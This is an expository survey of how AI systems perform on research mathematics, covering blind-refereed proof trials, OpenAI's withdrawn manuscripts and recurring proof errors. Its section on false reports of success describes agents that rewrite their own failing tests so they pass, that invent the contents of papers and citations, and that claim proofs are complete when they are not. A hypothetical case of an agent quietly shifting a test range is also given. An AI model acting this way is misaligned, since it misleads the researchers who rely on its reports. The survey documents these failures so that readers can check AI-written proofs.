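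In this pair, the model failed on an open research question. A popular shortcut replaces the Rényi curve with a straight line ρα that lies on or above it, and Sun and colleagues asked how much this loses. Nothing is lost for normal noise, because the curve is itself a straight line, but for Laplace noise the curve levels off while the line keeps rising. A useful answer would relate the loss to such features of the noise. The model instead assumed a minimum loss involving a constant c and concluded that the total loss is at least c/2 times the sum of the squared values of ρ, but it never calculated c for any kind of noise.

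### Do models execute a strategy better than they choose one?

Sun and colleagues conclude that they do, and call the difference the execution–strategy gap. Two of their eight results fit this well: the copula proof with hints and the transfer-learning bound for a single source site. The variance calculation needed a warning about the model, and the privacy proof a reminder of an assumption.

In three of the four failures, the model already had a strategy. The prompts for the normality proof and the problem with several source sites named the tools, but the models failed to carry out the derivation. The copula strategy was sound. Only the open question about privacy had no known approach, and there the difficulty of choosing a strategy can't be separated from the difficulty of the problem. The case studies therefore better support the narrower claim that a hint from a specialist often helps,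 but that in a long derivation the model may replace the hardest step with an assumption even when it has the strategy.

The design can't settle the larger claim. Only the copula pair compares the same problem with different help; in the other pairs, the failed problem is also longer or more open. Sun and colleagues chose the problems, wrote the hints and judged the answers. Because they deliberately paired successes with failures, the four successes out of eight don't measure how often the models succeed. They also didn't compare attempts that included a hint with rerunning the original prompt, so a success after a hint may be due to the extra attempt. They acknowledge that eight problems are few, that newer models may do better, and that they tested general-purpose models without the tools and repeated checking of an agent.

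### Newer evidence on choosing a strategy

*Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* (Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) reports a cleaner test. Logistic regression models yes-or-no outcomes, and the paper studies how much better the best-fitting parameters can explain the data than the true ones. In the worst case with two parameters, this advantage grows like log log log n, which is about 1 for a million observations and 1.7 for 10^100. GPT-5.6 Sol models produced the proof that it grows no faster. Chardon and colleagues then condensed the process into one prompt with a list of hints. Given that prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro repeatedly proved the bound in a single response, but it failed without the last hint.

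The proof also shows how much a sharp bound can depend on the choice of tool. It divides the observations into about log log n blocks. Adding up a separate bound for each block gives log log n, which is valid but too large. A theorem about overlapping convex sets in the plane reduces the comparison to four blocks at a time, which lowers the bound to log log log n.

Two newer models, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5, proved more capable on another result in the same paper, a lower bound. In June 2026 they became the first of the tested models to find a construction similar to the paper's without a hint, working from the problem statement alone. Models up to GPT-5.4, which Sun and colleagues used for most of their examples, had made no decisive contribution to the paper.

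Some older results also count against a general gap. *Counting Cycles with Deepseek* (2025) reported that AI could solve a problem from network statistics when it had a clear strategy and step-by-step guidance. But by late 2025, GPT-5 Pro had suggested both of the key techniques in Dobriban's proof and left the details incomplete, which is the reverse of the gap. Sellke and Yin (2025), in *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, gave GPT-5.2 Pro no strategy. They asked whether the standard estimate of a normal distribution's variance always improves on average with more data, which was an open question even when the mean is known. The public model proved that it does on the first attempt, and in more than one dimension. The resulting formula gives an average error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, of about 0.36 with four observations and 0.07 with ten. Sellke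 and Yin had to correct one reversed inequality. They call an unreleased version of the model their own, so they had an interest in its success, but any reader can check the proof.

In two papers from neighbouring fields, models found a proof strategy and then strengthened a weak first result. Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, studies methods that minimise a convex function of d variables using only its values. GPT-5.6 Sol Pro proved that such methods need roughly d² evaluations, and Kerger writes that the model "solved the problem, not the author of this paper". The first version of the theorem applied only at an accuracy of order d^(−3), and the final one applies at d^(−1/2). For 100 variables, ignoring constants, these accuracies are one in a million and one in ten. For *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical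 risk minimization* (2026), ChatGPT proposed counting the misleading local minima in a thin shell. The first argument gave a lower bound on the probability of finding one, but the bound shrank to zero as the sample grew. Further work with GPT-5.6 Sol as both prover and verifier gave a positive bound that does not depend on the dimension, which the researchers had not expected.

A related difficulty remains with GPT-6 Astra. According to *Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026), a pure mathematics paper, the model found a key lemma and its proof by itself. It did not find a lower bound that the author already knew and had needed to arrive at the theorem, although it could prove the bound when given the statement. Like the earlier case reports, these papers give no success rate.

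### Assumptions behind a statistical theorem

A better choice of strategy does not ensure that the theorem has the right assumptions. In statistics, assumptions are easy to miss because authors often leave them unstated. *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* (Coretto, 2026) examines 32 mathematical conditions behind results in asymptotic statistics. The cited sources state 22 of them and leave nine implicit. The remaining condition concerns a standard proof that an estimator is approximately normal. The proof uses a law of large numbers, which guarantees that an average converges at any parameter value fixed in advance. But the proof applies this law at a value between the estimate and the truth, which depends on the data, so the step needs a stronger law.

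The proof of a textbook theorem may cover fewer cases than the theorem's wording suggests. *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) gives the example of a theorem on the smallest error any estimator can achieve. The opening lines of the proof restrict how error is measured and which estimators are considered, but the theorem's statement includes neither restriction. An agent that reads only the statement before citing the theorem relies on a more general result than the printed proof establishes.

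Qingyuan Zhao (2026), in *Supplementary information*, documents how GPT-5.6 Sol and other models helped write a paper on clinical trials that compare several treatments with one control group. If the control patients happen to do badly, every treatment looks good at once, so the comparisons are not independent. The AI found by simulation that an exploratory method rejected true null hypotheses slightly too often for this reason, and switched to a test designed for a shared control. AI reviewers at first accepted short arguments that the paper's tests were valid, but later reviewers found missing details, including some about composite null hypotheses. The hypothesis that a treatment is no better than the control is composite because it covers harmful treatments as well as useless ones, and a proof for an effect of exactly zero does not automatically cover the harmful ones.

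## How often AI proofs survive expert review

The case reports and paired studies don't include the number of failed attempts. A few tests and one very large release of AI-written mathematics do include a total to measure successes against, but the total differs by source and may be the number of problems tried, proofs submitted or manuscripts published.

### Ten lemmas with hidden answers

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians published ten questions from their own research and kept the answers encrypted for about a week. According to *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026), most of the questions were lemmas from larger works, each with a known proof of roughly five pages or less. The answers had never appeared online or in a talk, so a model could not look them up. The group tried about 20 questions on GPT and Gemini models before choosing the ten.

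Anyone could take part, with as much human help as they liked, and the organizers, Abouzaid and colleagues, did not grade the results. They warned that ten questions without a grading scheme are not a benchmark. The scores people quote come from later reviews. According to Liu, experts judged about five solutions from an internal OpenAI model to be correct. A majority of assessors accepted six from Aletheia, a research agent that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini Deep Think model. Boldt (2026) recalls in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* that many of the solutions collected were unsatisfying or defective.

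Aletheia solved six of the ten problems, and all six that it answered. *RMA* (2026), which had experts regrade solutions to these problems without knowing which system wrote them, points out that Aletheia released nothing for the other four. The second figure matters more to someone who already has a proof in hand, because an agent that returns nothing when it is stuck leaves fewer wrong proofs to catch.

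Counting documents gives a third figure. Aletheia released two answers to problem 7, and *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes one of them as invalid. That answer contains two proofs, one with a well-hidden fatal error and another that relies on it. At least one of Aletheia's seven or more documents was therefore wrong, even though problem 7 counts as solved.

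### Blind refereeing

The June 2026 round was much stricter. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected ten new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. They first gave each problem to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and other models for up to 30 minutes, and none solved any of them. They then ran four AI systems themselves, giving each system 24 hours for all ten problems and no human help.

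Thirty specialists refereed the answers, with two or three on each. They saw only code names such as Ocelot and Badger. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Correcting an error or a gap counted as a minor revision if the referees would trust a competent mathematician to do it without showing them the result. A correct proof passed even if its writing or citations were bad.

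| System | Main model | Flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot | GPT-5.5 Pro | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro alone | GPT-5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Of the 39 solutions, 17 (44 percent) passed. ProofCouncil has only nine solutions because errors in OpenAI's service stopped it from answering problem 6. Technical faults also corrupted parts of the Momus run, so its one passing solution may understate what it can do.

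For seven of the ten problems, at least one of the four systems gave an answer that passed, and summaries of the test often quote this figure. A researcher could match it only by running all four systems and knowing which answer to believe. The best single system, ProofCouncil, gave passing answers to six problems. Abouzaid and colleagues think it would plausibly have solved problem 6 as well, which may be why Howlett (2026), in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*, gives the best score as "six or seven". GPT-5.5 Pro alone is closer to what most people use. It answered every problem, and half of its answers failed.

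An answer that passes review can still be incomplete. One problem amounts to a question about weighted voting. Each voter says yes independently with probability p, and the weights add up to 1. For which p do the yes votes have a total weight of at least p with probability at least p? The condition fails for three voters with equal weights and p = 0.4, because at least two of them would have to say yes, and the probability of that is only 0.352.

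The mathematicians who set the problem could prove the inequality only for p up to 10^(−46). They suspect proving it for every p up to 1/3 may be about as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years. ProofCouncil proved it for certain fractions, such as 1/3 and 1/4, and showed that it fails for every p between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The referees passed this partial answer and called it novel. UCLA Moonshot and GPT-5.5 Pro tried to prove the inequality for every p up to 1/3. Both relied on lemmas that their cited sources do not contain, and the referees rejected both proofs.

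The time a problem took its human authors was a poor predictor of whether AI would solve it. All four systems solved the topology problem, for which the authors had found a counterexample within a few hours. GPT-5.5 Pro also solved the lattice problem, essentially flawlessly and for $11, though two mathematicians had spent four to five months of serious effort on it. No system came close to solving Larry Guth's geometry problem, which had taken him about two weeks of part-time work. On a problem about matroids, the contributors had estimated a 40 to 50 percent chance that an advanced AI would give a clear and correct verification, and none of the four answers passed.

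The referees did not always agree either. They debated whether ProofCouncil's matroid proof needed major revisions or deserved rejection. To build a test set for proof checkers, *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) left out one error-ridden system and every solution on which referees disagreed, leaving 16 of the 39 solutions. Disagreements between neighbouring grades matter less for the pass rate, unless they are between minor and major revisions.

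### The October test

First Proof held another round in October, testing five newer systems on problems with known proofs of up to 12 pages. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) explains that referees now scored correctness from −1 to 1, and an answer counted as correct at 0.5 or above. A wrong proof could lose points, while a blank or openly partial answer scored zero. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), this scoring makes the burden of reading a wrong proof part of the evaluation.

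First Proof (2026) reports that each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. ProofCouncil, now built mainly on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine, and GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven. MerLean, another academic system, solved four. Humanize, built on the open-weight model Kimi K3, solved none, and all its answers contained major errors. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone.

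First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists Anthropic's entry, Siege, as running on Claude Opus 5.5. Siege submitted proofs for five problems, three of them correct, and submitted nothing for five others. MerLean solved four problems, but it submitted ten proofs, so a smaller share of its proofs were correct. Across all five systems, 23 of 45 submitted proofs were correct.

OpenAI's model scored five of ten in June and seven of ten in October, but the problems and rules were different, which is why *From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds. Ten problems is also a small sample. Even if they were randomly chosen research lemmas, seven successes would fit a true success rate between about 35 and 93 percent, and nine would fit a rate between about 55 and almost 100 percent. The test therefore can't establish how much ProofCouncil's extra machinery adds to the model. It does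 show that the choice of model matters a great deal, since scores on the same ten problems ranged from zero to nine.

### Problems without a known answer

Humans had already solved every First Proof problem, so each was known to be solvable. Researchers usually don't have that assurance. Two other trials used problems that were open, or at least appeared to be.

Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, and a public database records which ones people have solved. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 of those marked open. *From Solvers to Research* reports that Aletheia resolved 13 of them. For eight, it found a solution already in the literature. The other five solutions, less than one percent of the 700, appeared to be new. Liu counts four open problems that Aletheia solved autonomously.

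This rate is calculated over all the problems attempted, so a problem on which Aletheia gave up counts the same as one for which it wrote a wrong proof. It therefore does not mean that more than 99 percent of Aletheia's proofs were wrong. The problems also vary widely in difficulty, and some marked open were merely obscure. Liu mentions Erdős Problem 397, which GPT-5.2 Pro solved in January 2026. It turned out to have been on a Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2012.

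A smaller trial is closer to how a researcher would use a coding agent. An, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *QED*, asked seven experts for unsolved research questions whose answers would be worth publishing, and received 18. The QED system can use Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI to write proofs, and its designers built it in response to failures they had seen in such agents. Without human guidance, it solved five of the 18, in algebraic geometry, fluid equations, probability and inverse problems.

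The expert who set each question checked the proof and confirmed that the result was original and nontrivial. These experts knew their problems well but also knew that the proofs came from QED, so their review was less independent than First Proof's. Three of the five results were comparable to work that specialist journals publish. An and colleagues do not report every failure in full, because mathematicians are still working on some of the problems. They add that many of the unsolved problems are longstanding and widely considered hard, so a different choice of questions could have made the 28 percent much higher or lower.

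QED has its own verifier, and in the configuration that An and colleagues report on, the experts accepted every draft the verifier passed, so the 13 failures did not leave them with 13 wrong proofs to check. A system that discards its bad drafts can therefore fail on most problems even though nearly every proof it outputs is correct.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts produced by an unreleased model, far more AI-written proofs than any of these trials had graded. OpenAI sorted the manuscripts into 372 families of related results, and none named a human author. Their claims included the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about how well algorithms can approximate hard problems, and a much faster method for multiplying large matrices.

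Fewer than half of the manuscripts came with a formal proof. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in the catalogue *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The release was work in progress, and outside mathematicians would have to do much of the checking.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error. An argument in one manuscript needed a certain count to be zero, and with the correct sign it was not. Such a count can depend on positive and negative terms cancelling. In a made-up example, 3 − 3 is 0, but if the second term should have been positive, the total is 6, and any step that relied on the zero is unsupported.

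The same error also invalidated a construction that the other two manuscripts relied on. The construction lacked the required property, so both manuscripts started from a false premise, even if every later step was correct. A reader who trusted the construction and checked only the new material could have missed the problem. One of the withdrawn papers concerned Weil classes on abelian eightfolds, a subject connected with the Hodge conjecture, and few mathematicians could have checked it quickly.

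OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and a fix to one outdated citation, according to *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. An OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the company corrects errors when it finds them and withdraws papers it cannot repair. The Association for Human Mathematics, a group of professional mathematicians, objected that nobody in the field had asked for this work and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with OpenAI.

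OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4 percent) and withdrew or revised 17 in total (2.4 percent). These percentages reflect only the problems that people had found and OpenAI had acted on within a few days, when hardly anyone could have read more than a small part of the collection, so they are not error rates. Both also count one mistake three times, because OpenAI had split the work that depended on it into three papers.

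In November, Liu's notes still gave the October figures of three manuscripts withdrawn and fourteen revised. They also report that a checking agent found mistakes in all eleven of the OpenAI preprints it was tried on, so the number of manuscripts with errors is probably well above 17, though many of the errors may be easy to repair. Other results have held up. For example, outside researchers re-proved the matrix multiplication bound, as Andreas Maier reported in November. Anyone who wants to build on a manuscript can check its status in the revision history that OpenAI keeps with the collection.

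### Why the percentages don't compare

OpenAI's release yields very different percentages depending on what is counted. Its 372 families are about nine percent of the roughly 4,000 problems attempted, while more than 99 percent of the manuscripts survived the first day. Both kinds of figure can be accurate. In an invented example, an agent tries 100 problems, writes a correct proof for 10 and a wrong one for 40, and gives up on the rest. A check catches 36 of the wrong proofs, which leaves 14 manuscripts to publish. The agent has solved 10 percent of the problems. Of the proofs it wrote, 20 percent are correct, and of those it published, 71 percent are correct.

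First Proof allowed no human selection between the system and the referees, so its pass rates are more comparable to the 20 percent in this example. OpenAI's release is more comparable to the 71 percent, but nobody knows how strict its filter was. An agent that privately discards weak drafts, as QED does, moves its pass rate from the first kind of figure towards the second without getting better at mathematics.

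The choice of problems affects the rates just as much. First Proof made its June round harder than a typical set of research lemmas by screening out questions that ordinary models could answer in half an hour, but easier than open research by accepting only questions with a short known proof. Nobody has measured which effect is stronger. The Erdős problems range from forgotten exercises to questions that specialists have failed to solve for decades, so an average over all 700 is a poor guide to any one of them.

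In all of these figures, a wrong proof also counts as correct until somebody finds the error. The First Proof referees did most of their work at two-day meetings, which is little time for dense proofs of up to 12 pages. One referee considered UCLA Moonshot's answer to the lattice problem technically flawless but wrote that it was "quite difficult to check line-by-line". That proof is correct as far as anyone knows, but approval from two or three experts in two days is weaker evidence than years of use by people who depend on the result.

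The closest comparison for a researcher with one new proof is a single model's record on problems it had to answer without a filter. On such problems, OpenAI's models scored five of ten in June and seven of ten in October. Those systems worked alone, whereas a researcher can question the agent and ask it to repair a step. But the researcher's lemma may be false, in which case no repair will produce a correct proof.

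## How AI-written proofs go wrong

An AI-written proof can go wrong in the statement it proves, the results it cites, its reasoning, or the agent's account of the work. Reading every line with equal care is a poor way to check for all of these errors, because the algebra can be flawless even when the proof establishes a different statement from the one intended.

An and colleagues ran Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI on research problems and listed seven recurring failures. Three appear in the text of the proof. The other four are workflow faults that make a bad proof more likely to be written or to go unnoticed, but often leave no trace in the text.

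| Failure | What happens | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Problem modification | The model proves a slightly different statement | Proof |
| Citation hallucination | The model cites theorems or sources that don't exist or don't contain the claim | Proof |
| Misallocated effort | Easy steps get full detail and the hardest step gets a vague phrase | Proof |
| Context contamination | The model checks a proof with its own earlier reasoning in view and tends to accept it | Workflow |
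| Unstable plans | The model drops a strategy at the first difficulty and starts another | Workflow |
| Unfocused verification | One checker with too many tasks misses serious errors | Workflow |
| Single-model bottleneck | Every agent in the system has the same blind spots | Workflow |

The list is based on the experience of people who were building a remedy, and it includes few counts. Referees' reports on other systems describe the same three proof faults in more detail.

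### A different claim

Swapping "for every" and "there is" can turn a hard theorem into an easy one. If every lock has a key that opens it, it doesn't follow that one master key opens them all. In February's First Proof questions, Paul Nelson asked for a single function W that works for every representation π in a large family. When Abouzaid and colleagues tried the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, some answers chose W after fixing π. That version is much easier and its solution is well known, but only some of the answers mentioned the change. A reader can catch the swap by checking what the proof had already fixed when it chose each object. Here, a line such as "given π, choose W" would show that W may depend on π.

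An added assumption is harder to notice when the statement of the result doesn't mention it. Bui-Thanh (2026), in *The AI Research Assistant*, gives an example from work with Claude and ChatGPT on rules for approximating integrals. On the interval from 0 to 1, one rule takes the average of f(0) and f(1) and adds a twelfth of f′(0) − f′(1). The AI assumed that the second derivative f″ never changes sign, which is a legitimate restriction, but then derived a perfect error bound by treating f″ as constant. A function with constant f″ is at most quadratic, and the rule integrates it exactly. The function x⁴ also meets the stated assumption, since its second derivative, 12x², is never negative, but the rule gives 1/6 while the true integral is 1/5. Bui-Thanh calls such output "plausible nonsense" and found the error only by going through the derivation in detail, although the bound was a warning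 sign because it was too good for the stated assumptions.

Sometimes an agent is right to add an assumption. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes AI audits of theorems from 50 papers in a leading journal. In seven papers, the printed theorem was false as stated because it left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. In eleven others, the mistake was in the formal version. An agent that adds "n is at least 2" may therefore be correcting the researcher's statement, but it has to say so. In one of QED's successful projects, the experts had set conditions that were too weak. The first solution met them all but was a degenerate case the experts had not meant to allow. They strengthened the conditions, and QED solved the stricter version.

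A model can also solve an easier, related problem instead of the one it was given. Lauren Williams asked for a Markov chain, a random process with fixed rules for moving between states, that settles into a particular distribution. Certain polynomials define that distribution, and Williams required that the rules not be written in terms of them. The best answers used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which builds the rules from the formula for any desired distribution. Because the algorithm works for every distribution, using it reveals nothing specific to this one. Other answers replaced the polynomials with a simpler family, for which Williams and two coauthors had already published a solution.

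The statement may even keep its wording while one of its terms changes meaning. Abouzaid and colleagues report that in the June round Momus invented a definition of "proper proximality", the property the problem was about. It cited a paper written before anyone had defined the property for the objects in question. Checking the theorem against the prompt therefore has to include comparing the definitions.

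### Support that isn't there

GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to Guth's geometry problem relies on a "Quoted Theorem", which it cites as Proposition 9.1 of one of Guth's papers. The paper contains no such statement. The invented theorem is essentially the problem itself, so the rest of the proof is trivial. The first citation to look up is one that removes the whole difficulty of the problem.

Misquoting a real theorem by one word can do as much damage. In June's problem on a stochastic equation, GPT-5.5 Pro's proof required a property, labeled the "key point" in its answer, to hold at every point, but the result it cited guarantees the property only at almost every point. "Almost every" permits exceptions on a set of size zero. For instance, a function that is 1 at x = 0 and 0 elsewhere is zero almost everywhere, but not at 0. One referee thought a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error.

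A proof may also cite a real theorem and quote it correctly, but use it where it doesn't apply. The Lefschetz number is a whole number computed from a map of a space to itself. For suitable compact spaces, such as a sphere, a nonzero value guarantees that the map leaves some point where it is. The answers to Shmuel Weinberger's question in February relied on a similar lemma for spaces that are not compact. Weinberger refuted the lemma with a shift of the real line, such as x ↦ x + 1, which moves every point but has Lefschetz number −1 as the answers defined it. To catch this kind of error, a reader has to list the theorem's hypotheses and find where the proof establishes each one.

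The June referees flagged wrong, irrelevant or invented citations in at least 12 of the 39 answers. An and colleagues report that without a dedicated citation check, a high percentage of the citations by Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had such faults. When they removed QED's rule that the prover must state each cited theorem exactly, the prover misstated a theorem in a way that made its use invalid. Without the dedicated citation check, one attempt depended on a theorem found only in unpublished research notes.

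Sometimes an AI-written proof gives no citation for an essential claim. Martin Hairer asked whether a certain measure from quantum field theory keeps the same sets of probability zero after a smooth shift. It does not. One proof by Gemini 2.5 Flash started from the claim that the measure is equivalent to a simpler one, the Gaussian free field, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The claim is true in two dimensions but false in three, and Hairer's question was about three. The remaining steps follow correctly from this false claim.

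Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, found at least one unsupported essential claim in each of the eight Gemini proofs they examined, but no citation they could confirm as invented. They searched the proofs for phrases such as "well-known" and "standard argument" and had a second model judge the hits. This found an unsupported claim in four proofs. The other four had none of these phrases at the crucial point, for example because the proof applied a real theorem to a case its hypotheses don't cover. Such phrases are therefore worth checking, but their absence is weak evidence that a proof is sound. The sample was small, the model was already weak for its time, and the results were compared only with the paper's own manual audit.

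### Gaps and slips in the argument

The June referees complained most consistently that the answers explained routine steps in careful detail and hurried past the hard ones. UCLA Moonshot's system explained why (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1. GPT-5.5 Pro's matroid proof was mostly clear, but its crucial step was a vague paragraph that appealed to standard arguments and cited important books unrelated to the claim. This is probably because the models can imitate thousands of written examples of routine steps but have no examples of a new one.

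An and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave GPT-5.5 Pro two probability problems, five times each. All ten attempts left out essential steps. Both problems needed matching lower and upper bounds. Without QED's rule that the prover must mark the hardest step and write it out in full, the model worked out the easier lower bound but only sketched the upper bound. A reader can look for the place where the proof suddenly becomes less detailed. If one sentence covers the step that makes the theorem new, that sentence needs checking before any of the long calculations.

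A typical gap in analysis and probability is moving a limit inside an integral without naming a condition that permits it. The exchange can change the value. For example, let f_n equal n strictly between 0 and 1/n, and 0 everywhere else. The area under each f_n is 1, so the limit of the integrals is 1. But at any fixed point the values are eventually 0, so the limit function is 0 and its integral is 0. The theorems that permit the exchange require some condition, such as that a single function with finite area lies above all the f_n.

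Constants can hide a similar problem. Suppose a statistician estimates p uncorrelated averages from n observations, each with variance 1. The expected total squared error is p/n, which can correctly be written as C/n for any fixed p. If a later step lets p grow with n, the bound C/n still looks as if it shrinks to zero. But C equals p, so when p = n the error is 1 at every sample size. This is the master-key mistake in a less visible form, because the proof has a different C for each p but needs one C that works for all of them. Writing C(p) instead of C from the start usually exposes the error. The convention that C "may change from line to line" makes it easier to miss.

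Slips in signs, exponents and indices are more local. On the first page of its answer to Guth's problem, Momus stated two inequalities with sides that scale differently. Multiplying two of the lengths by c multiplies the left sides by c⁴ and the right sides by c⁵. Neither inequality can hold at every scale. In Bui-Thanh's project, the AI dropped factorials from a formula for repeated integration by parts. One correct instance, for integrals from 0 to 1, is

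∫f = f(1) − f′(1)/2! + ½∫x²f″.

For f(x) = x, the right side is 1 − 1/2, which is correct. Without the 2!, it would be 0. The simplest test, the constant function f(x) = 1, would not have revealed the error because it gives the right answer either way.

Bui-Thanh also met a circular argument. The aim was to show that certain coefficients at the two ends of an interval mirror each other. The AI's proof assumed that symmetry, and when Bui-Thanh objected, its next proof assumed the symmetry of a related polynomial, which does not hold in general. On another occasion, the AI stated as a general theorem that such coefficients always mirror each other, and supplied a believable proof. A single integration by parts refutes it. In

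∫f = f(1) − ∫xf′,

again from 0 to 1, the coefficient of f(1) is 1 and that of f(0) is 0. The symmetry holds only under a further condition, which the AI's statement left out.

In geometry, a proof can get every local step right and still fail because the pieces don't fit together. For example, near any point of a circle, one can label positions with a continuously varying angle, but the label changes by 360 degrees after a full turn, so no such label works for the whole circle. The answers to Mohammed Abouzaid's question about smoothing a surface made of flat faces had this kind of gap. They correctly smoothed the surface near each corner and had a method for the edges, but in one answer, smoothing the corners changed the surface near the edges, so the method for the edges no longer applied. Abouzaid knew there had to be a gap because the answers never discussed whether the separate choices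 were compatible, but finding the exact line where the proof failed still took a careful reading.

### False reports of success

A coding agent also runs tests and reports the results, and these reports can be wrong. In *Claude Code for the Working Mathematician*, Lipshitz writes that Claude often declares success without having succeeded, and that many of its "proofs" have fundamental gaps. For example, when Claude's code fails tests that Claude also wrote, it often changes the tests so that they pass instead of fixing the code. When it cannot open a paper, it sometimes invents the contents.

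In a hypothetical proof session, an agent tests a lemma's inequality for n from 1 to 50, and it fails at n = 7. The agent then starts the test at n = 8, perhaps with a comment about small cases, and reports that all tests pass. The report is literally true, but the lemma as stated is false. A reader may not notice the problem in the final script, because starting at 8 can look reasonable, but comparing the script with its first version would reveal the change.

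Tao told Live Science that AIs with a goal "will cheat like crazy to achieve the goal", and prompts often set one. In June, the prompt for GPT-5.5 Pro included the instruction "do not return until a complete proof is achieved". GPT-5.5 Pro presented its proof for the stochastic equation as complete and unconditional, while UCLA Moonshot's system, which uses the same model, reported a gap in its own. With only one run of each, we can't tell whether the instruction caused this difference.

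Bui-Thanh's AI introduced the formula with the missing factorials as the result of "a thorough verification". In a later exchange, a missing check was a better clue that something was wrong. The AI found a formula for one coefficient and, without being asked, checked it against four known cases, but it gave a formula for the next coefficient without checking it. When Bui-Thanh asked for the check, the formula failed, and the AI then argued, wrongly, that finding a simple formula was not tractable. Bui-Thanh suspected an error in one of the weights, and when the AI redid the calculation, it found a simple formula that is correct. An agent's claim that something is impossible therefore needs as much checking as its claim to have proved something.

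Workflow faults are harder to infer from the finished text. In QED's simpler mode, the prover kept changing strategy on the two probability problems, and no draft exceeded ten pages. With a separate agent to make the plan and keep to it, the system produced proofs of 20 and 15 pages, which the expert accepted. The stable plan left room to work out the difficult upper bounds, though An and colleagues don't treat length as a measure of quality. A lemma that the proof never uses may be left over from an abandoned plan. UCLA Moonshot's answer to Guth's problem, for example, dwells on an estimate that leads nowhere. An unused lemma is harmless in itself, but the step it was meant to support may now lack a justification.

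### What stronger models get wrong less often

The improvement Lipshitz had noticed by July included fewer false reports of success and fewer invented citations, but this is one experienced user's impression. The best counts of proof failures come from *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which tested several models on 245 proof problems from undergraduate courses, doctoral qualifying exams and similar sources. It classified the failures of a strong model, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, and a much weaker one, Intern-S2-Preview-35B.

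| Type of error | Weaker model | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective or misread problem | 48 | 41 |
| Unsupported premise or misapplied theorem | 17 | 12 |
| Faulty reasoning or calculation | 81 | 26 |
| Incomplete argument or wrong reference to an earlier step | 18 | 2 |
| Other | 13 | 13 |
| All failures | 177 | 94 |

From the weaker model to GPT-5.5, faulty reasoning fell by two thirds and incomplete arguments almost disappeared, but the number of proofs that started in the wrong direction hardly changed. These proofs make up 27 percent of the weaker model's failures and 44 percent of GPT-5.5's. Readers should therefore spend a larger share of their time checking what the proof sets out to prove when it comes from a strong model.

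The counts have limits. Both models date from 2026 and come from different developers, so the counts compare a strong model with a weak one, and only indirectly new models with old ones. An automatic grader decided which proofs had failed, and in a separate test on difficult cases it rejected about a fifth of the correct proofs. Exam problems are also shorter than research lemmas. The June referees found many incomplete arguments from GPT-5.5 Pro on research problems, so the figure of 2 probably doesn't apply to them.

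Citations improved less clearly. In February, some test runs cited lemmas that don't exist, and one apparently cited a paper that doesn't exist. Four months later, the referees found faulty citations in more than half of GPT-5.5 Pro's ten answers. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suspect that stronger models misapply real theorems more often because they know more of them, but their eight proofs all came from one weak model, so they can't test this. GPT-6 Astra's seven passes out of ten in October suggest that errors have become rarer, but don't show which kinds.

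### Which errors a proof can survive

Kong and colleagues distinguish fatal errors, which break the chain of reasoning, from recoverable ones, which a minor correction or an extra justification can fix. Their experts had to read each proof to the end because a recoverable error often comes before a fatal one. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* counts 24 errors in 13 flawed answers from the June round, almost two per answer. The rest of a proof therefore still needs checking after its first error is repaired.

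The size of an error on the page is a poor guide to its severity. OpenAI lost three manuscripts to one wrong sign, while the terms missing from GPT-5's covariance formula did no lasting harm to the theorem of Diez and colleagues. To judge an error, a reader has to trace it through the later steps and see what they require.

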